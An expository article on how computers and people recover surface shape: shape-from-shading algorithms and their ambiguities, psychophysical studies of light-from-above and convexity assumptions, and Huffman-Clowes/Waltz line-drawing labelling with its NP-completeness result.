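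dx/ds = R_p, dy/ds = R_q, dz/ds = pR_p + qR_q, dp/ds = E_x, dq/ds = E_y.

The first two equations fix the direction of the next step in the image, the third updates the height and the last two update the slopes. A photograph does not generally show how the slopes change from one point to the next, but in this one direction the program can calculate the change of slope from the change of brightness. Differentiating E = R with respect to x gives E_x = R_p p_x + R_q q_x. On a smooth surface q_x equals p_y, so the right-hand side is the change in p along the direction (R_p, R_q).

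Horn's method also needs a starting point where the slopes are already known. On an ordinary matte surface, this is the brightest point, whose normal points straight at the light. But R_p and R_q are both zero there, so a curve started at that point never leaves it. Horn therefore built a small spherical cap on the brightest point and started a ring of curves from the cap's edge. The cap's radius could be a rough guess, but before the program could begin, the user had to specify whether the surface was convex or concave at that point, which people judge at a glance.

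It also needed other facts, including the light's position and how the material reflects light at every angle. One could measure the reflectance by placing a sphere of the same material in the picture. The earliest success of this kind also relied on special knowledge of a material. In 1966 Thomas Rindfleisch of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory recovered the shape of parts of the moon from pictures taken by the Ranger spacecraft. Because the dark lunar plains reflect light in an unusual way, one brightness value determines the slope along a predictable straight line in the image. Adding up the slopes along that line gives a profile of the ground.

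On less suitable surfaces, the curves become inaccurate because a small error in brightness sends the next step in a slightly wrong direction, and the errors accumulate. Any change in the surface's colour also produces a false shape. Horn considered a flat, sloping board with paint that gets steadily darker towards one end. The method returns a smooth curved surface, and nothing in the result indicates a mistake. But if the paint is dark on one half of the board and light on the other, the result contains a sudden break, which suggests an error. Face make-up works because changes in colour can look like changes in shape, so darkening the side of a cheek makes it seem to recede more steeply.

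### Minimising the error

Ikeuchi and Horn replaced the curves with a grid. Their program keeps an estimate of the surface's orientation at every grid point and adjusts all of them repeatedly. It describes orientation with two numbers, f and g, because the slopes p and q become infinite at the outline of an object and f and g do not. The program looks for the orientations that minimise

∬ [f_x² + f_y² + g_x² + g_y² + w(E − R)²] dx dy.

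The first four terms are a smoothness penalty, which grows when neighbouring patches point in different directions. The last term is the brightness error, the squared difference between the photograph and the picture the estimated surface would produce. The weight w sets how much this error counts relative to smoothness, and should be smaller when the photograph is noisier.

On each pass, the program replaces f at every point with

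f* + w(E − R) ∂R/∂f,

where f* is the average of the four neighbouring values, and it treats g in the same way. Each patch first takes on the average orientation of its neighbours and then turns slightly to bring its brightness closer to the photograph. The orientations along the outline stay fixed throughout. Their influence spreads inwards by one grid point per pass, so an object 30 points wide needs at least 30 passes before one side can affect the other.

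With perfect information, the method's error on a computer-generated picture of a matte sphere was below 0.01% after 30 passes. The light in the picture was at 45 degrees to the line of sight. When the researchers gave the program a light position that was off by 7.5 degrees, the calculated height of the surface was wrong by up to 20%. When the position was off by 15 degrees, the height was wrong by about a third.

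The researchers tested the program on only one real image, a scanning electron microscope picture of a tiny protuberance on a young cannabis leaf. Such pictures suit the method unusually well because they contain no shadows and their brightness depends on how steeply each patch of the surface is tilted. The program still made the protuberance too flat when it used published data on how such surfaces scatter electrons. The shape agreed better with human judgement after the researchers calibrated the program on a roughly spherical droplet of resin in another picture of the same plant. An ordinary photograph of a room suits the method much less well because it has several lights, patterned materials, shadows and light bouncing between surfaces.

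Smith (1982), in *From Image Irradiance To Surface Orientation*, objected that the brightness equation requires detailed knowledge of both the lighting and the material, and showed that assuming smoothness does not make up for the information missing from the image. The smoothness penalty also makes the program accept some mismatch with the photograph in exchange for a smoother surface. Horn and Brooks add that the estimated orientations may not fit together into any surface, because the program adjusts the two components of each orientation as if they were independent.

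Additional photographs from the same position help far more, if each is lit from a different, known place. Each picture adds an equation for the same two slopes. Robert Woodham developed this method, called photometric stereo, and according to Horn and Brooks it involves little more than looking up the measured brightnesses in a table. They mention a 1984 system that used it to pick parts out of a pile. A conventional computer of the 1980s could therefore find the orientation of a surface when it had enough information.

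### Ill-posed problems and regularisation

Shape from shading can be ill-posed in all three ways described earlier. A noisy photograph may have no solution, because it is unlikely to match any smooth surface exactly. The bump and the dent are two solutions for one image. Small errors in brightness affect the estimated slant most where the surface nearly faces the light. If the light is behind the viewer and the albedo is 1, a patch that faces the viewer has a brightness of 1. Reading it as 0.99 changes the estimated slant from zero to 8 degrees. At a slant of 45 degrees, the same error changes the estimate by less than one degree.

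Regularisation is the standard treatment. The program finds the surface with the smallest sum of two quantities, the mismatch with the photograph and a penalty for being implausible, rather than one that reproduces the photograph exactly. Ikeuchi and Horn's integral has this form. The penalty, which expresses a prior assumption as a formula, selects one answer from infinitely many and keeps noise from producing a jagged surface.

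Horn and Brooks argue that shape from shading is not always ill-posed. They think the belief that it always is probably arose from methods that treat the surface's two slopes, p and q, as unrelated. These methods leave both slopes free at every point, so they need a penalty to choose among possible solutions. But the slopes of a real surface are linked, since p_y must equal q_x, and the brightest points and the outline provide further constraints. Horn and Brooks cite a theorem by Anna Bruss for a matte object lit from the viewer's position. If the image has a single brightest point of a suitable kind and the object's outline is a smooth closed curve, only one shape fits, apart from a reversal of depth.

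That exception matters more here than the theorem, because even under conditions chosen to make the solution unique, the reversed surface remains possible until somebody specifies whether the outline belongs to an object or a hole. Regularisation does not remove this ambiguity, because the smoothness penalty consists of squares and is the same for a dent as for the matching bump. If the light is behind the viewer, the brightness error is also the same for both. In that case, Ikeuchi and Horn's program can produce a bump only because the fixed orientations along the outline point outwards. Without them, if every patch initially faces the viewer, the update formula does not tilt the patches in either direction, and the estimated surface stays flat.

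### Asking only for the sign

A full depth map gives the height of the surface at every point, which means 10,000 numbers for an image of 100 by 100 points. If a patch is known to be either a bump or a dent, a single yes or no is enough to specify which.

The bas-relief ambiguity also affects this smaller question less. Stretching a surface in depth or adding a sloping plane to it does not change which way it curves. The uncertainty about height and tilt that prevents an exact reconstruction therefore does not affect the sign of curvature, unless λ is negative, which reverses it.

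Shading alone still cannot show whether a surface is convex or concave. *Shape From Shading* (Smith, 1983), a review of the early methods, showed that the shading around a point determines at most the ratio between the curvatures in two perpendicular directions. Reversing the sign of both curvatures turns a bump into a dent but leaves this ratio unchanged.

A viewer needs to add very little to the image to tell a bump from a dent. If a program assumed only that the light comes from somewhere above, it could compare the upper and lower sides of a round matte patch of uniform colour and answer "bump" if the upper side is brighter. The answer would stay the same even if the assumed direction were wrong by almost 90 degrees around the line of sight, whereas an error of 7.5 degrees made Ikeuchi and Horn's computed heights wrong by up to a fifth. Any computer could compare the two sides almost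 instantly, and people seem to rely on a similar assumption.

A program that assumes light comes from above would fail whenever the light came from below, and it would misclassify saddles because it has no category for them. It would also classify the standard shaded disc as a bump, as people do, although the disc is ink on flat paper.

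## The assumptions and shortcuts people rely on

Shading alone can't show whether a surface is a bump or a dent, so viewers who see only one of them must be relying on assumptions. Psychologists have found evidence for four: that one light illuminates the whole scene, that this light is above, that objects bulge overall, and that the viewer is looking down on a surface rather than up at it.

### One light, from above

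Adams, Kerrigan and Graf (2010), in *Efficient Visual Recalibration from Either Visual or Haptic Feedback*, showed people four shaded discs at a time, some with their shading rotated 180 degrees relative to the others. Observers generally saw discs with opposite shading as having opposite curvature. That makes sense if a single light falls on all four. If each disc could have its own light, all of them could just as well be bumps.

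The idea that people assume light comes from above is more than two centuries old. Liu and Todd (2004), in *Perceptual biases in the interpretation of 3D shape from shading*, trace the observation that bumps and hollows appear to swap when a picture is turned upside down to a report by Gmelin at the Royal Society of London in 1744. In 1786, the American scientist David Rittenhouse attributed the effect to people's knowledge of where light usually comes from.

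Experimenters measure the direction a person assumes light comes from by rotating the shading of a disc to many angles and asking each time whether the disc is convex or concave. The angle that gets the most "convex" answers indicates the assumed direction. In *Effects of Specular Highlights on Perceived Surface Convexity*, the average assumed direction was within about 3 degrees of straight overhead. The preference was broad, however, and the curve describing it was 69 degrees wide at half its height.

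Many other experiments have found that people assume light comes from left of vertical. *Assumed Lighting Direction in the Interpretation of Cast Shadows* cites estimates of 23 degrees left for right-handed people and 8 degrees for left-handed people. It also cites a study that found a leftward lean of 30 degrees in native English speakers and 8 degrees in native Hebrew speakers, which suggests that cultural habits play a part. Stone, Kerrigan and Porrill, in *Where is the light?*, conclude that each person has different expectations, giving some weight to every direction but the most to above left.

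When people assume that light comes from above, "above" could mean away from the ground, towards the top of the head or towards the top of the image on the retina. Barnett-Cowan, Ernst and Bülthoff (2018), in *Gravity-dependent change in the ‘light-from-above’ prior*, separated these meanings by strapping seven men into a seat on a robot arm. The arm tilted them sideways in steps of 30 degrees through a full circle, including upside down, while they judged shaded discs. The assumed light direction stayed, on average, between 20 and 32 degrees to the left of the top of the head. If "above" meant away from the ground, it would have swung all the way round relative to the head.

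Readers can check this with a disc that is white on the left and black on the right. It tends to look convex when they tilt their heads to the left and concave when they tilt them to the right.

The small changes with posture are harder to explain. When the head tilts, the eyes roll a few degrees the other way, so the retina does not turn as far as the head. That roll accounted for 28% of the variation in the averages. Adding a term for signals from the balance organs of the inner ear raised the figure to 94%, but Barnett-Cowan and colleagues acknowledge that the same curve could have another physiological cause. The assumption therefore depends mainly on the orientation of the eye and head, with a small correction that depends on gravity.

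Evidence about the actual lighting around a picture can also change the shapes people see in it. Proulx (2014), in *The perception of shape from shading in a new light*, found that a real light source nearby had this effect even when an obstacle kept its light from falling directly on the picture.

### Convex objects, seen from above

Liu and Todd point out that convex patches of surface are more common than concave ones because every solid object is convex overall. The best-known sign that people expect convexity is the hollow-mask illusion, in which the inside of a mould of a face looks like an ordinary face bulging outwards. If people relied only on shading and assumed that light comes from above, a hollow mask lit from above would look hollow. The expectation of a convex face must therefore be strong enough to outweigh the assumption about lighting.

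The hollow-face illusion doesn't depend entirely on familiarity with faces. Harold Hill and Vicki Bruce found that it also occurs with an upside-down face and with the mould of a potato. Langer and Bülthoff (2000), in *A prior for global convexity in local shape from shading*, noted that the potato mould had a closed, rounded outline, like that of a solid object, so observers might have been responding to evidence in the image rather than assuming the surface was convex.

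Langer and Bülthoff used computer graphics to make randomly rippled surfaces whose overall shape was obvious from outlines, shadows and perspective. Some were half-cylinders that bulged towards the viewer, some were hollow half-cylinders and some were flat. Eight observers judged whether a marked point lay on a small hill or in a small valley. Their overall accuracy was only 47%, and they did much better on the bulging surfaces than on the hollow ones. They would have done equally well on both if they had used the visible overall shape to interpret the shading. Even on plainly hollow surfaces, they judged the ripples as if the whole surface bulged.

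In a second experiment, 12 new observers saw the half-cylinders turned on their sides, so that some marked points lay on parts that faced upwards like a floor and others on parts that faced downwards like a ceiling. Earlier work had found that people prefer to see an ambiguous surface as a floor. Langer and Bülthoff summarised the results with a formula for the probability of a correct answer:

p = 0.51 + 0.10L + 0.13G + 0.11V.

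L is +1 when the light is above and −1 when it is below. G is +1 for a surface that bulges overall and −1 for a hollow one, and V is +1 for a floor and −1 for a ceiling. The formula gives 85% correct when all three match people's assumptions and 17%, far worse than guessing, when none does. The three coefficients are similar, so light from above mattered no more here than the other two assumptions.

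The preference for seeing surfaces from above may also explain the crater illusion, in which a crater in a photograph can look like a mound when the photograph is upside down. Liu and Todd attribute most examples of the illusion to a tendency to see the upper parts of a picture as farther away, as they are when one looks down at the ground. Textbooks often present the illusion as evidence that people assume light comes from above, but Liu and Todd show that a textured surface with no smooth shading inverts in the same way.

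According to Liu and Todd, the best evidence that people make an assumption about light comes from surfaces that directly face the viewer and contain equal amounts of bump and dent, because the other assumptions then cancel out. Kleffner and Ramachandran's shaded discs are an example. Turning a picture upside down can make bumps look like dents and dents look like bumps. This happens most easily when the relief is too shallow to cast shadows. Deeper bumps and dents with visible shadows tend to keep their apparent shape.

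### Combining two assumptions

Bayes' rule shows how assumptions of different strengths combine. Suppose that a viewer assigns a probability of 0.6 to a surface being convex and 0.8 to the light coming from above, and treats the two as independent. These numbers are illustrative. There are four possible situations, since the surface can be convex or concave and the light can come from above or below.

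| Surface | Light | Probability | Bright end of the disc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | above | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | top |
| Concave | below | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | top |
| Concave | above | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | bottom |
| Convex | below | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | bottom |

If the disc is bright at the top, only the first two rows remain possible. The probability that it is convex is 0.48/(0.48 + 0.08), or 0.86. If the disc is bright at the bottom, the probability that it is concave is 0.32/(0.32 + 0.12), or 0.73. Both assumptions favour a bump in the first case, but they conflict in the second, so the viewer should be less sure of the dent.

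If c is the probability that a surface is convex and a is the probability that light comes from above, a disc that is bright at the bottom is more likely to be concave than convex only if (1 − c)a > c(1 − a), which simplifies to a > c. A viewer who expects convexity more strongly than overhead light should therefore see a bump whichever end is bright.

Some people seem to behave this way. Four of Liu and Todd's seven observers strongly preferred convex answers and had no preference about where the light came from. One strongly preferred light from above and had no preference for convexity, one had both preferences, and one had neither. In the cast-shadow experiment described earlier, most people called discs convex even with white at the bottom. *Directional Bias in the Perception of Cast Shadows* concludes that the preference for convexity completely overturned the assumption that light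 comes from above.

The same calculation applies to the hollow mask. If the probability that a face is convex (c) is 0.99 and the probability that light comes from above (a) is still 0.8, then a face whose shading fits a hollow mask lit from above has a 0.198/(0.198 + 0.008), or about 0.96, probability of being convex.

Adams and colleagues fitted a similar model to their observers' answers, with a continuous range of possible light directions instead of two. Their model gives each answer as often as that answer is probable, so in the example it would call the disc with the bright top convex 86% of the time rather than always. With one set of expectations about light for each person, the model accounted for about 92% of the variation in the answers. This fit shows that people's answers change with the direction of shading much as the calculation predicts, but it does not establish that the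 brain multiplies probabilities.

### Whether the assumptions are learned

People's assumption that light comes from above is usually correct, and it could come from experience or from evolution. Researchers can test this by raising animals under unusual light. In 1950 Eckhard Hess reported that chicks raised with light from below came to peck at photographs of grain with shadows above it, whereas ordinary chicks preferred grain with shadows below it. This suggested that chicks learn where light comes from.

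Wayne Hershberger got a different result in 1970 after training chickens to tell real bumps from real dents and then testing them with shaded photographs. Chickens raised with light from below applied what they had learned to the photographs in the same way as chickens raised with light from above. According to the review *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)*, Hershberger took this to mean that the assumption of light from above is innate.

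Human adults can adjust their assumption about where light comes from. Adams, Graf and Ernst (2004), in *Re-learning the light source prior*, first measured the direction of light that each observer assumed. The observers then looked at shaded discs while touching virtual shapes in the same place. The experimenters chose which discs would feel convex so that the shapes fitted a light 30 degrees to one side of the assumed direction. When observers later judged discs by sight alone, their assumed direction had moved towards the new one. The training also changed how light or dark they judged a folded card to be, a task they had not practised, so it had affected an assumption about light as well as their answers about discs.

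In 2010, Adams and colleagues published an experiment that tested what makes such training work. One group touched the shapes while looking with one eye. A second group touched them while also seeing their true depth with both eyes, and learned much less despite having more information. A third group touched nothing and saw the true depth only at intervals, but learned as much as the first. The groups that learned well had often seen a disc as one shape and then discovered that it was the other. Adams and colleagues call this the "oops" factor. Among observers who trained for a second day, some effect lasted for several days, even though they returned to ordinary lighting between tests.

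Champion and Adams (2007), in *Modification of the convexity prior but not the light-from-above prior*, also trained observers by touch, but measured the effects with visual search as well as shape judgements. Training reduced the usual advantage of searching among bumps rather than dents, which suggests that it weakened the assumption of convexity. Champion and Adams infer that experience can alter this assumption at an early stage of vision, before attention is involved. The result for light is harder to interpret, because the assumption about light changed when observers judged shapes directly but not in the search task.

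Long experience outside the laboratory may have similar effects. *Classification images for aerial images capture visual expertise for binocular disparity* compares novices with experts who work with aerial survey images, in which the light often comes from below the line of sight. The novices assumed light from above more strongly than the experts did, and some experts tended to assume light from below.

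Carl Granrud and colleagues found in 1985 that seven-month-old infants, but not five-month-olds, responded to a picture of a shaded dome as if the light came from above. In *Interactions between "light-from-above" and convexity priors in visual development*, Thomas, Nardini and Mareschal tested children aged 4 to 12 and adults with a shaded ring shaped like a mint with a hole. They found that the way people combined the assumptions that light comes from above and that surfaces are convex changed with age.

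None of these results settles where the assumption comes from. *Bayesian cognitive science, predictive brains, and the nativism debate* argues that researchers have confused whether an assumption can change with whether a general learning process could have produced it. An assumption could be inborn but adjustable, or learned but hard to change later. The touch experiments show that adults can revise the assumption, but not that they learned it. Hershberger's experiments with chickens suggest that it can develop without normal lighting in at least one species. In human infants, the response appears between five and seven months, which is consistent with either learning or maturation.

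### Reading dents from the brightness pattern

People may also judge shape without solving the brightness equation, for example by treating darker regions as deeper. Under a cloudy sky, light arrives from many directions, and the sides of a hollow block some of it from reaching the bottom. *Shading Beats Binocular Disparity in Depth from Luminance Gradients* reports that observers saw brighter regions of a striped pattern as closer. But the rule fails when light shines straight into a hollow and makes the bottom the brightest part.

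A more flexible shortcut uses the curvature of a plot of brightness along a line across the image. The plot is concave wherever it dips, meaning that a point there is darker than the average of its neighbours on either side. For example, if three neighbouring points have brightnesses of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6, the middle one is darker than the average of the outer two, 0.65. The calculation needs no information about the light or the material.

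Todd, Yu and Phillips explain in *Qualitative perception of 3D shape from patterns of luminance curvature* (2023) why such dips in brightness are useful. A smooth object curves outwards where it turns out of sight, so any hollow along a slice through it must lie between two bulges. Unless someone has arranged the lighting specially, the brightness will also dip somewhere along that slice.

The darkest point in a hollow is often slightly to one side of the deepest point. If the light is on the right, the hollow's right wall faces away from it and is dark, while the left wall is bright. The deepest point lies between the two walls, to the left of the darkest point. A viewer can correct for this by comparing the brightness of the object's edges. If the right edge is much brighter than the left, the light is on the right.

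Todd and colleagues tested whether people use these dips. They made computer images of four irregular, smoothly curved objects under four kinds of lighting, and chose four horizontal slices of each object for people to judge. Ten observers looked with one eye and placed a dot at the deepest point of every hollow they saw along a slice. They judged each of the 64 combinations five times. The researchers also calculated the curvature of both the surface and the brightness along the same slices.

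Observers placed 81% of 4,372 dots where the brightness plot was concave, though such regions made up only 43% of the slices. Observers also allowed for the direction of the light. In one example lit from the left, they marked the hollow on every trial and placed their dots near its deepest point instead of its darkest.

The observers' mistakes are stronger evidence that they relied on dips in brightness. About 20% of the dots marked dips in brightness where the surface had no hollow. One slice was convex along its whole length, but the surface also twisted up and down across it, which darkened part of the image. Observers marked a hollow there on every trial, an error they would not have made if they had recovered the true surface.

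In a second experiment, the objects appeared to be made of glossy paint, black velvet, satin or wax. These materials don't follow the equation for matte surfaces, yet most dots still fell in the dips. The share of false hollows rose to 32%, probably because shiny and velvety materials create more misleading dips.

People must also use other information, because they marked real hollows on 74% of trials and false ones on only 44%. *Perception of surface concavities and convexities from patterns of image shading* (Yu, Phillips and Todd, 2022), a conference summary with the same design, reports a higher detection rate (88%) but a similar share of dots in the dips (79%). In *Qualitative shape from shading* (2025), observers marked ridges and valleys, and their marks resembled the curvature of the real surface more closely than that of the brightness. They ignored some clearly visible dips that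 did not correspond to valleys. Brightness curvature therefore seems to be one of several sources of information that people use.

People probably also rely on an object's outline. When Todd and colleagues reversed light and dark in a picture of an object with a visible outline, its apparent shape hardly changed. When they did the same to a rippled surface with no outline, the bumps seemed to turn into dents and the dents into bumps, but the boundaries between them stayed in place. The brightness pattern can therefore show where a surface changes between convex and concave without showing which regions are hollow.

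### How accurate people are

How effortless it feels to see a shaded bump is a poor guide to accuracy. In Langer and Bülthoff's first experiment, observers had up to three seconds per answer but took just under one second on average, and they were right about half the time. They did not use the remaining time to check their impression against the shadows, outlines and perspective in the image.

Erens and colleagues asked observers to sort shaded patches into eight bands. The observers had practised with feedback and had four seconds to look at each patch, but they scored close to chance without a clue to the light's direction. The researchers also tested them with a cast shadow that revealed this direction, and then with a light that moved through eight positions. In theory, the moving light provides enough information to determine the shape.

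| Shape | Correct with a fixed light and a shadow | Correct with a moving light and a shadow |
|---|---|---|
| Bumps | 28–52% | 53–83% |
| Saddles | 16–21% | 14–43% |
| Dents | 18–32% | 26–42% |

The ranges cover the four observers, and guessing would give 12.5%. A choice in a neighbouring band counted as wrong, so the test was much stricter than asking whether a patch was convex or concave. Even so, the moving light helped far more with bumps than with dents for most observers, and saddles remained difficult. The observers said they had to reason out their answers from the sequence of images, so the task took effort. The observer with the highest scores was also one of the experimenters.

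Liu and Todd asked a simpler question in a more natural setting. Their images showed a room about 3 metres across, with a rounded bump or dent a metre wide in the far wall. A lamp in the ceiling or floor lit the scene. Seven observers, including the two researchers, adjusted a curve on the screen to show whether the wall bulged or receded and by how much. The researchers could add or remove cast shadows, highlights and light reflected between surfaces.

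Even without those additions, the images contained enough information for a correct answer. The wall was brightest near the lamp, so an observer could work out whether the light came from above or below. Brightness changed in the same direction across a bump as across the surrounding wall, and in the opposite direction across a dent. Yet observers were right only 56% of the time in the first experiment. They answered "convex" on 80% of trials and correctly identified 26% of the dents.

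The dents in that experiment had sharp rims, which observers might have mistaken for the outline of a solid object. When Liu and Todd smoothed the edges in a second experiment, accuracy for dents rose to 43%. Observers were right on 49% of trials, no better than chance, when there were neither cast shadows nor highlights, and on 71% when there were both. Light reflected between surfaces, which in theory helps to reveal a dent, made no difference.

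Observers also judged deeper bumps to be deeper, but they underestimated the depth of dents, and those estimates did not change with the actual depth. Liu and Todd suggest that evidence for a dent conflicts with the expectation of a bump, and that the resulting compromise looks nearly flat.

People make fewer errors about the general pattern of a surface. Todd and colleagues describe an experiment by Egan and Todd (2015) in which observers judged the orientation of many points on shaded objects. The researchers used these judgments to reconstruct the shape each person saw. About 60% of the error came from seeing too little depth, and 28% from a slant towards the light. Both distortions belong to the bas-relief family, so they leave bumps and dents in place. About 10% came from other changes in shape, and the remaining 2% from inconsistency between sessions. These objects had visible outlines,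 which may explain why observers did much better than those who judged isolated patches.

### A solution or a good bet

The results near 50% depend on how the experiments were designed, and don't necessarily mean that people are bad at telling bumps from dents. Liu and Todd showed bumps and dents equally often, with the light equally often above and below. The assumption that light comes from above, which is usually right in daily life, was therefore wrong half the time.

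Suppose that surfaces are convex 60% of the time, that light comes from above 80% of the time, and that a viewer always picks the more probable shape given the shading. The viewer is right whenever the light is above, which happens in 80% of cases (48% with convex surfaces and 32% with concave ones). In an experiment that shows convex and concave surfaces lit from above and below equally often, the same viewer scores 50%, because the light is above only half the time. People's accuracy in everyday scenes therefore depends on how often their assumptions hold there, which a balanced experiment is not designed to measure.

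When people see an isolated patch of shading, they mostly guess whether the surface is convex or concave. They do not work out the light and the material and then solve for the surface. If they did, the floor lamp in Liu and Todd's room would have caused them little trouble, and Langer and Bülthoff's observers would not have scored below chance when their assumptions were wrong. But shadows and highlights improve the guess, training can change it, and the brightness pattern gives real information about where a surface bends.

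Koenderink, van Doorn and Pont (2012) argue in *Shading, a View from the Inside* that evolution favours useful vision, whether or not it is accurate. They distinguish a viewer who must give a definite answer from shading, and so has to guess, from one who uses shading to limit the answers that other cues allow. They think the second case is probably the usual one. Erens and colleagues' comparison with other research supports this view, since people sort the same kinds of shape much better when they can use both eyes or see the surface move. Someone looking at a real bowl can usually avoid the guessing that a shaded disc in a laboratory requires.

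## Labelling convex and concave edges in line drawings

A line drawing of a box has no shading, yet people easily see which of its edges stick out. Such drawings are hard for computers for a different reason than shaded images are. Each line can mean only a few things, but the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of lines. Computer scientists have proved how much computation it can take to find a combination that works.

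### Four labels and a short list of junctions

In 1971 David Huffman in the United States and Max Clowes in Britain published a way to describe these drawings. Kirousis sets out the labels in *On Effectively Labeling Planar Projections of Polyhedra*. A plus sign marks a convex edge, such as the nearest upright edge of a box, and a minus sign marks a concave edge, such as the line where a wall meets the floor. The viewer can see both faces that meet at these edges. An arrow marks an occluding edge, where one face hides the other, and points so that the visible face is on its right. Since the arrow can point either way along the line, each line has four possible labels.

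The scheme covers flat-faced solids in which exactly three faces meet at every corner. It assumes that a slight change of viewpoint would not add or remove lines. Under these conditions, lines can meet in only four ways, and each type of junction has very few possible labellings.

| Junction | Conceivable labellings | Legal labellings |
|---|---|---|
| L: two lines | 16 | 6: both occluding, with the nearer face inside or outside the bend (2); one −, one occluding with the nearer face inside (2); one +, one occluding with the nearer face outside (2) |
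| Arrow: a shaft between two barbs | 64 | 3: shaft + and barbs occluding; shaft + and barbs −; shaft − and barbs + |
| Y: three lines, with every angle under 180° | 64 | 5: all +; all −; one − and two occluding (3) |
| T: a stem meeting a straight crossbar | 64 | 4: crossbar occluding, stem with any label |

Many of the exclusions hold because the faces are flat. For example, the two arms of an L cannot both be convex, because the same two faces would have to meet along both arms, and two planes can meet only along a single straight line.

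### Filtering a drawn cube

A cube seen corner-on looks like a hexagon with a Y in the middle. It has nine lines, and each can take one of four labels, so there are 4⁹, or 262,144, ways to label the drawing. Three arrow junctions and three L junctions alternate around the outline, and the shaft of each arrow is one of the lines of the Y.

Waltz's MIT doctoral thesis, *Generating Semantic Descriptions From Drawings of Scenes With Shadows* (1972), introduced a procedure called filtering that avoids trying every combination of labels. The program lists the legal labellings of each junction, then compares neighbouring junctions. A line must have the same label at both ends, so the program deletes any labelling that gives a line a label not allowed at its other end. One deletion can rule out further labellings, so the program repeats the comparison until nothing changes.

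On the cube, the procedure works like this:

1. When the barbs of an arrow junction are occluding, the nearer face is always inside the hexagon. The program therefore deletes the three L labellings that need it outside: the one with both arms occluding and the two that contain a plus.

2. No L now allows a plus on the outline, so each arrow junction loses the labelling with a minus on the shaft and pluses on the barbs.
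3. Every shaft must now be a plus, so the only labelling left for the Y is the one with three pluses.

The three inner lines are now known to be convex. Each of the six outline lines can still be occluding or concave, which leaves 64 combinations. The two barbs of an arrow junction must have the same label, which reduces the number to eight, and the two arms of an L junction cannot both be concave, which reduces it to four. In one of these, the cube floats free. In the other three, it is attached to the floor, to a wall behind it on the left, or to a wall behind it on the right.

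The cube is convex in all four readings, which differ only in what it touches. People can also see a hollow corner in such a drawing, but the rules exclude it because it would have to be made of three thin plates, and the scheme allows only solids.

In the first few scenes, the filter left exactly one label on every line, so Waltz did not need the search he had expected to run through the remaining combinations. In more complicated scenes, a few lines stayed ambiguous, including some that Waltz could not label with certainty himself. The running time grew in proportion to the number of lines.

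Waltz's scenes also contained shadows, and the program used a much larger set of labels. A Y junction alone had almost 3,000 legal labellings. This extra detail made the task easier. A corner that casts a shadow usually allows only one arrangement of lit and unlit regions around it, which restricts every line bordering those regions. With a coarser set of labels, the filter kept some labels that could not belong to any complete solution.

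The program started from a line drawing, not a photograph, and usually failed if more than a few lines were missing. When several interpretations were possible, it could apply an optional rule favoring convex objects, much as people do. In one scene, the rule gave the wrong interpretation, leaving an object with nothing to support it.

### Why some drawings are hard

Despite Waltz's success, there is probably no method that is fast on every drawing, because the problem is NP-complete. Kirousis and Papadimitriou (1988) proved this in *The complexity of recognizing polyhedral scenes*, both for deciding whether a drawing has a legal labelling and for deciding whether it shows a possible solid. Both results hold even if only three faces meet at each corner and there are no shadows.

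The proof relies on Boolean satisfiability, a type of logic puzzle where the task is to find out whether the letters in a statement can each be set to true or false so that the whole statement is true. For example, "(A or B or C) and (not A or not B) and (B or not C)" is true when A is true and B and C are false. The number of possible choices grows from eight with three letters to about 10³⁰ with 100.

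Kirousis and Papadimitriou showed how to turn any such puzzle into a drawing that has a legal labelling exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Roughly, a line with two possible labels can stand for a letter that is true or false. Connected lines carry that choice across the drawing to junctions that have a legal labelling only if part of the statement is true. A program that could label every drawing quickly could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

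Filtering may not help with these drawings, because it compares only neighbouring junctions. Two labels for a line can both fit the junctions nearby even if one leads to a contradiction far away. If 60 such choices remained, a program that tried a billion combinations per second could take more than 36 years to try them all.

### Why ordinary drawings are easier

The theorem rules out a fast method that works for every drawing (unless every NP-complete problem has a fast method), but it does not show that typical drawings are hard. Kirousis found that if a program knows one non-occluding line at each Y junction, it can determine whether the drawing has a legal labelling in time proportional to the number of lines. The program does not need to know whether those non-occluding lines are convex or concave.

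The drawing often supplies this information. The shaft of an arrow junction is never occluding, so a line that runs from a Y to the shaft of an arrow qualifies, as all three lines of the Y in the cube do. Kirousis thought that most natural drawings would need little or no outside information, and that this might explain why Waltz's program worked so well.

Labelling is also easier when the directions of the edges are known. Kirousis and Papadimitriou found a fast method for scenes in which every edge runs in one of three perpendicular directions, as in a simple building. More generally, labelling takes linear time if the program has the drawing's vanishing points, where the images of parallel edges meet when extended. A program can often find these from the drawing itself.

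*Random Polyhedral Scenes* (Solbach, Voland and colleagues, 2018) describes a 1998 experiment in which Parodi and colleagues measured how hard typical drawings are to label. They drew randomly generated scenes of flat-faced solids, so that every drawing showed a possible scene, and timed several labelling methods. One was a blind search, which tries labels in a fixed order and backs up after each contradiction. Its median time grew exponentially with the complexity of the drawing. When knowledge of such scenes guided the search, the median time grew only in proportion to the number of junctions. Drawings that are hard to label can occur, but random scenes rarely produce them.

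Solbach and colleagues conclude that vision guided by the image alone is intractable in general, but that even a little knowledge of the task can make it manageable. This does not show a difference between people and computers, because the search that used such knowledge was a computer program.

Real engineering drawings can still be hard to label. Martin and Suzuki, who wanted to turn drawings of machine parts into computer models, reported that there was no reliable method for the general labelling problem. Traditional methods were unacceptably slow when more than three faces met at a corner.

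Nobody has shown that people can solve the hard cases, so the theorem is not evidence that brains can do something computers cannot. Anyone who could label every drawing at a glance could solve enormous logic puzzles by looking at drawings that encode them. Even much simpler figures mislead people. In the Penrose triangle, three straight bars seem to join at right angles in a closed loop. Each corner looks possible on its own, and viewers have to follow the bars around to discover that the object is impossible.

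Labelling programs can make a similar mistake. Kirousis describes a drawing that has a legal labelling but cannot show a real solid, because two flat faces would have to meet along two different lines. A separate method by Kokichi Sugihara can detect such errors quickly once the lines have labels.

### How people search among drawn blocks

Enns and Rensink (1991), in *Preattentive Recovery of Three-Dimensional Orientation From Line Drawings*, tested how quickly people extract solid shape from lines alone. Ten observers, half of whom had experience with search experiments, looked for one differently oriented item in displays of 1, 6 or 12 items.

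| Items | Slope, target present (ms per item) | Slope, target absent (ms per item) |
|---|---|---|
| Right-angled blocks | 7 | 12 |
| Truncated pyramids, with two faces edge-on to the viewer | 51 | 96 |
| Right-angled blocks seen corner-on | 16 | 21 |
| Similar blocks with skewed corners | 37 | 66 |
| Right-angled blocks with the junctions erased | 52 | 80 |
| Right-angled blocks with part of each line erased | 63 | 101 |

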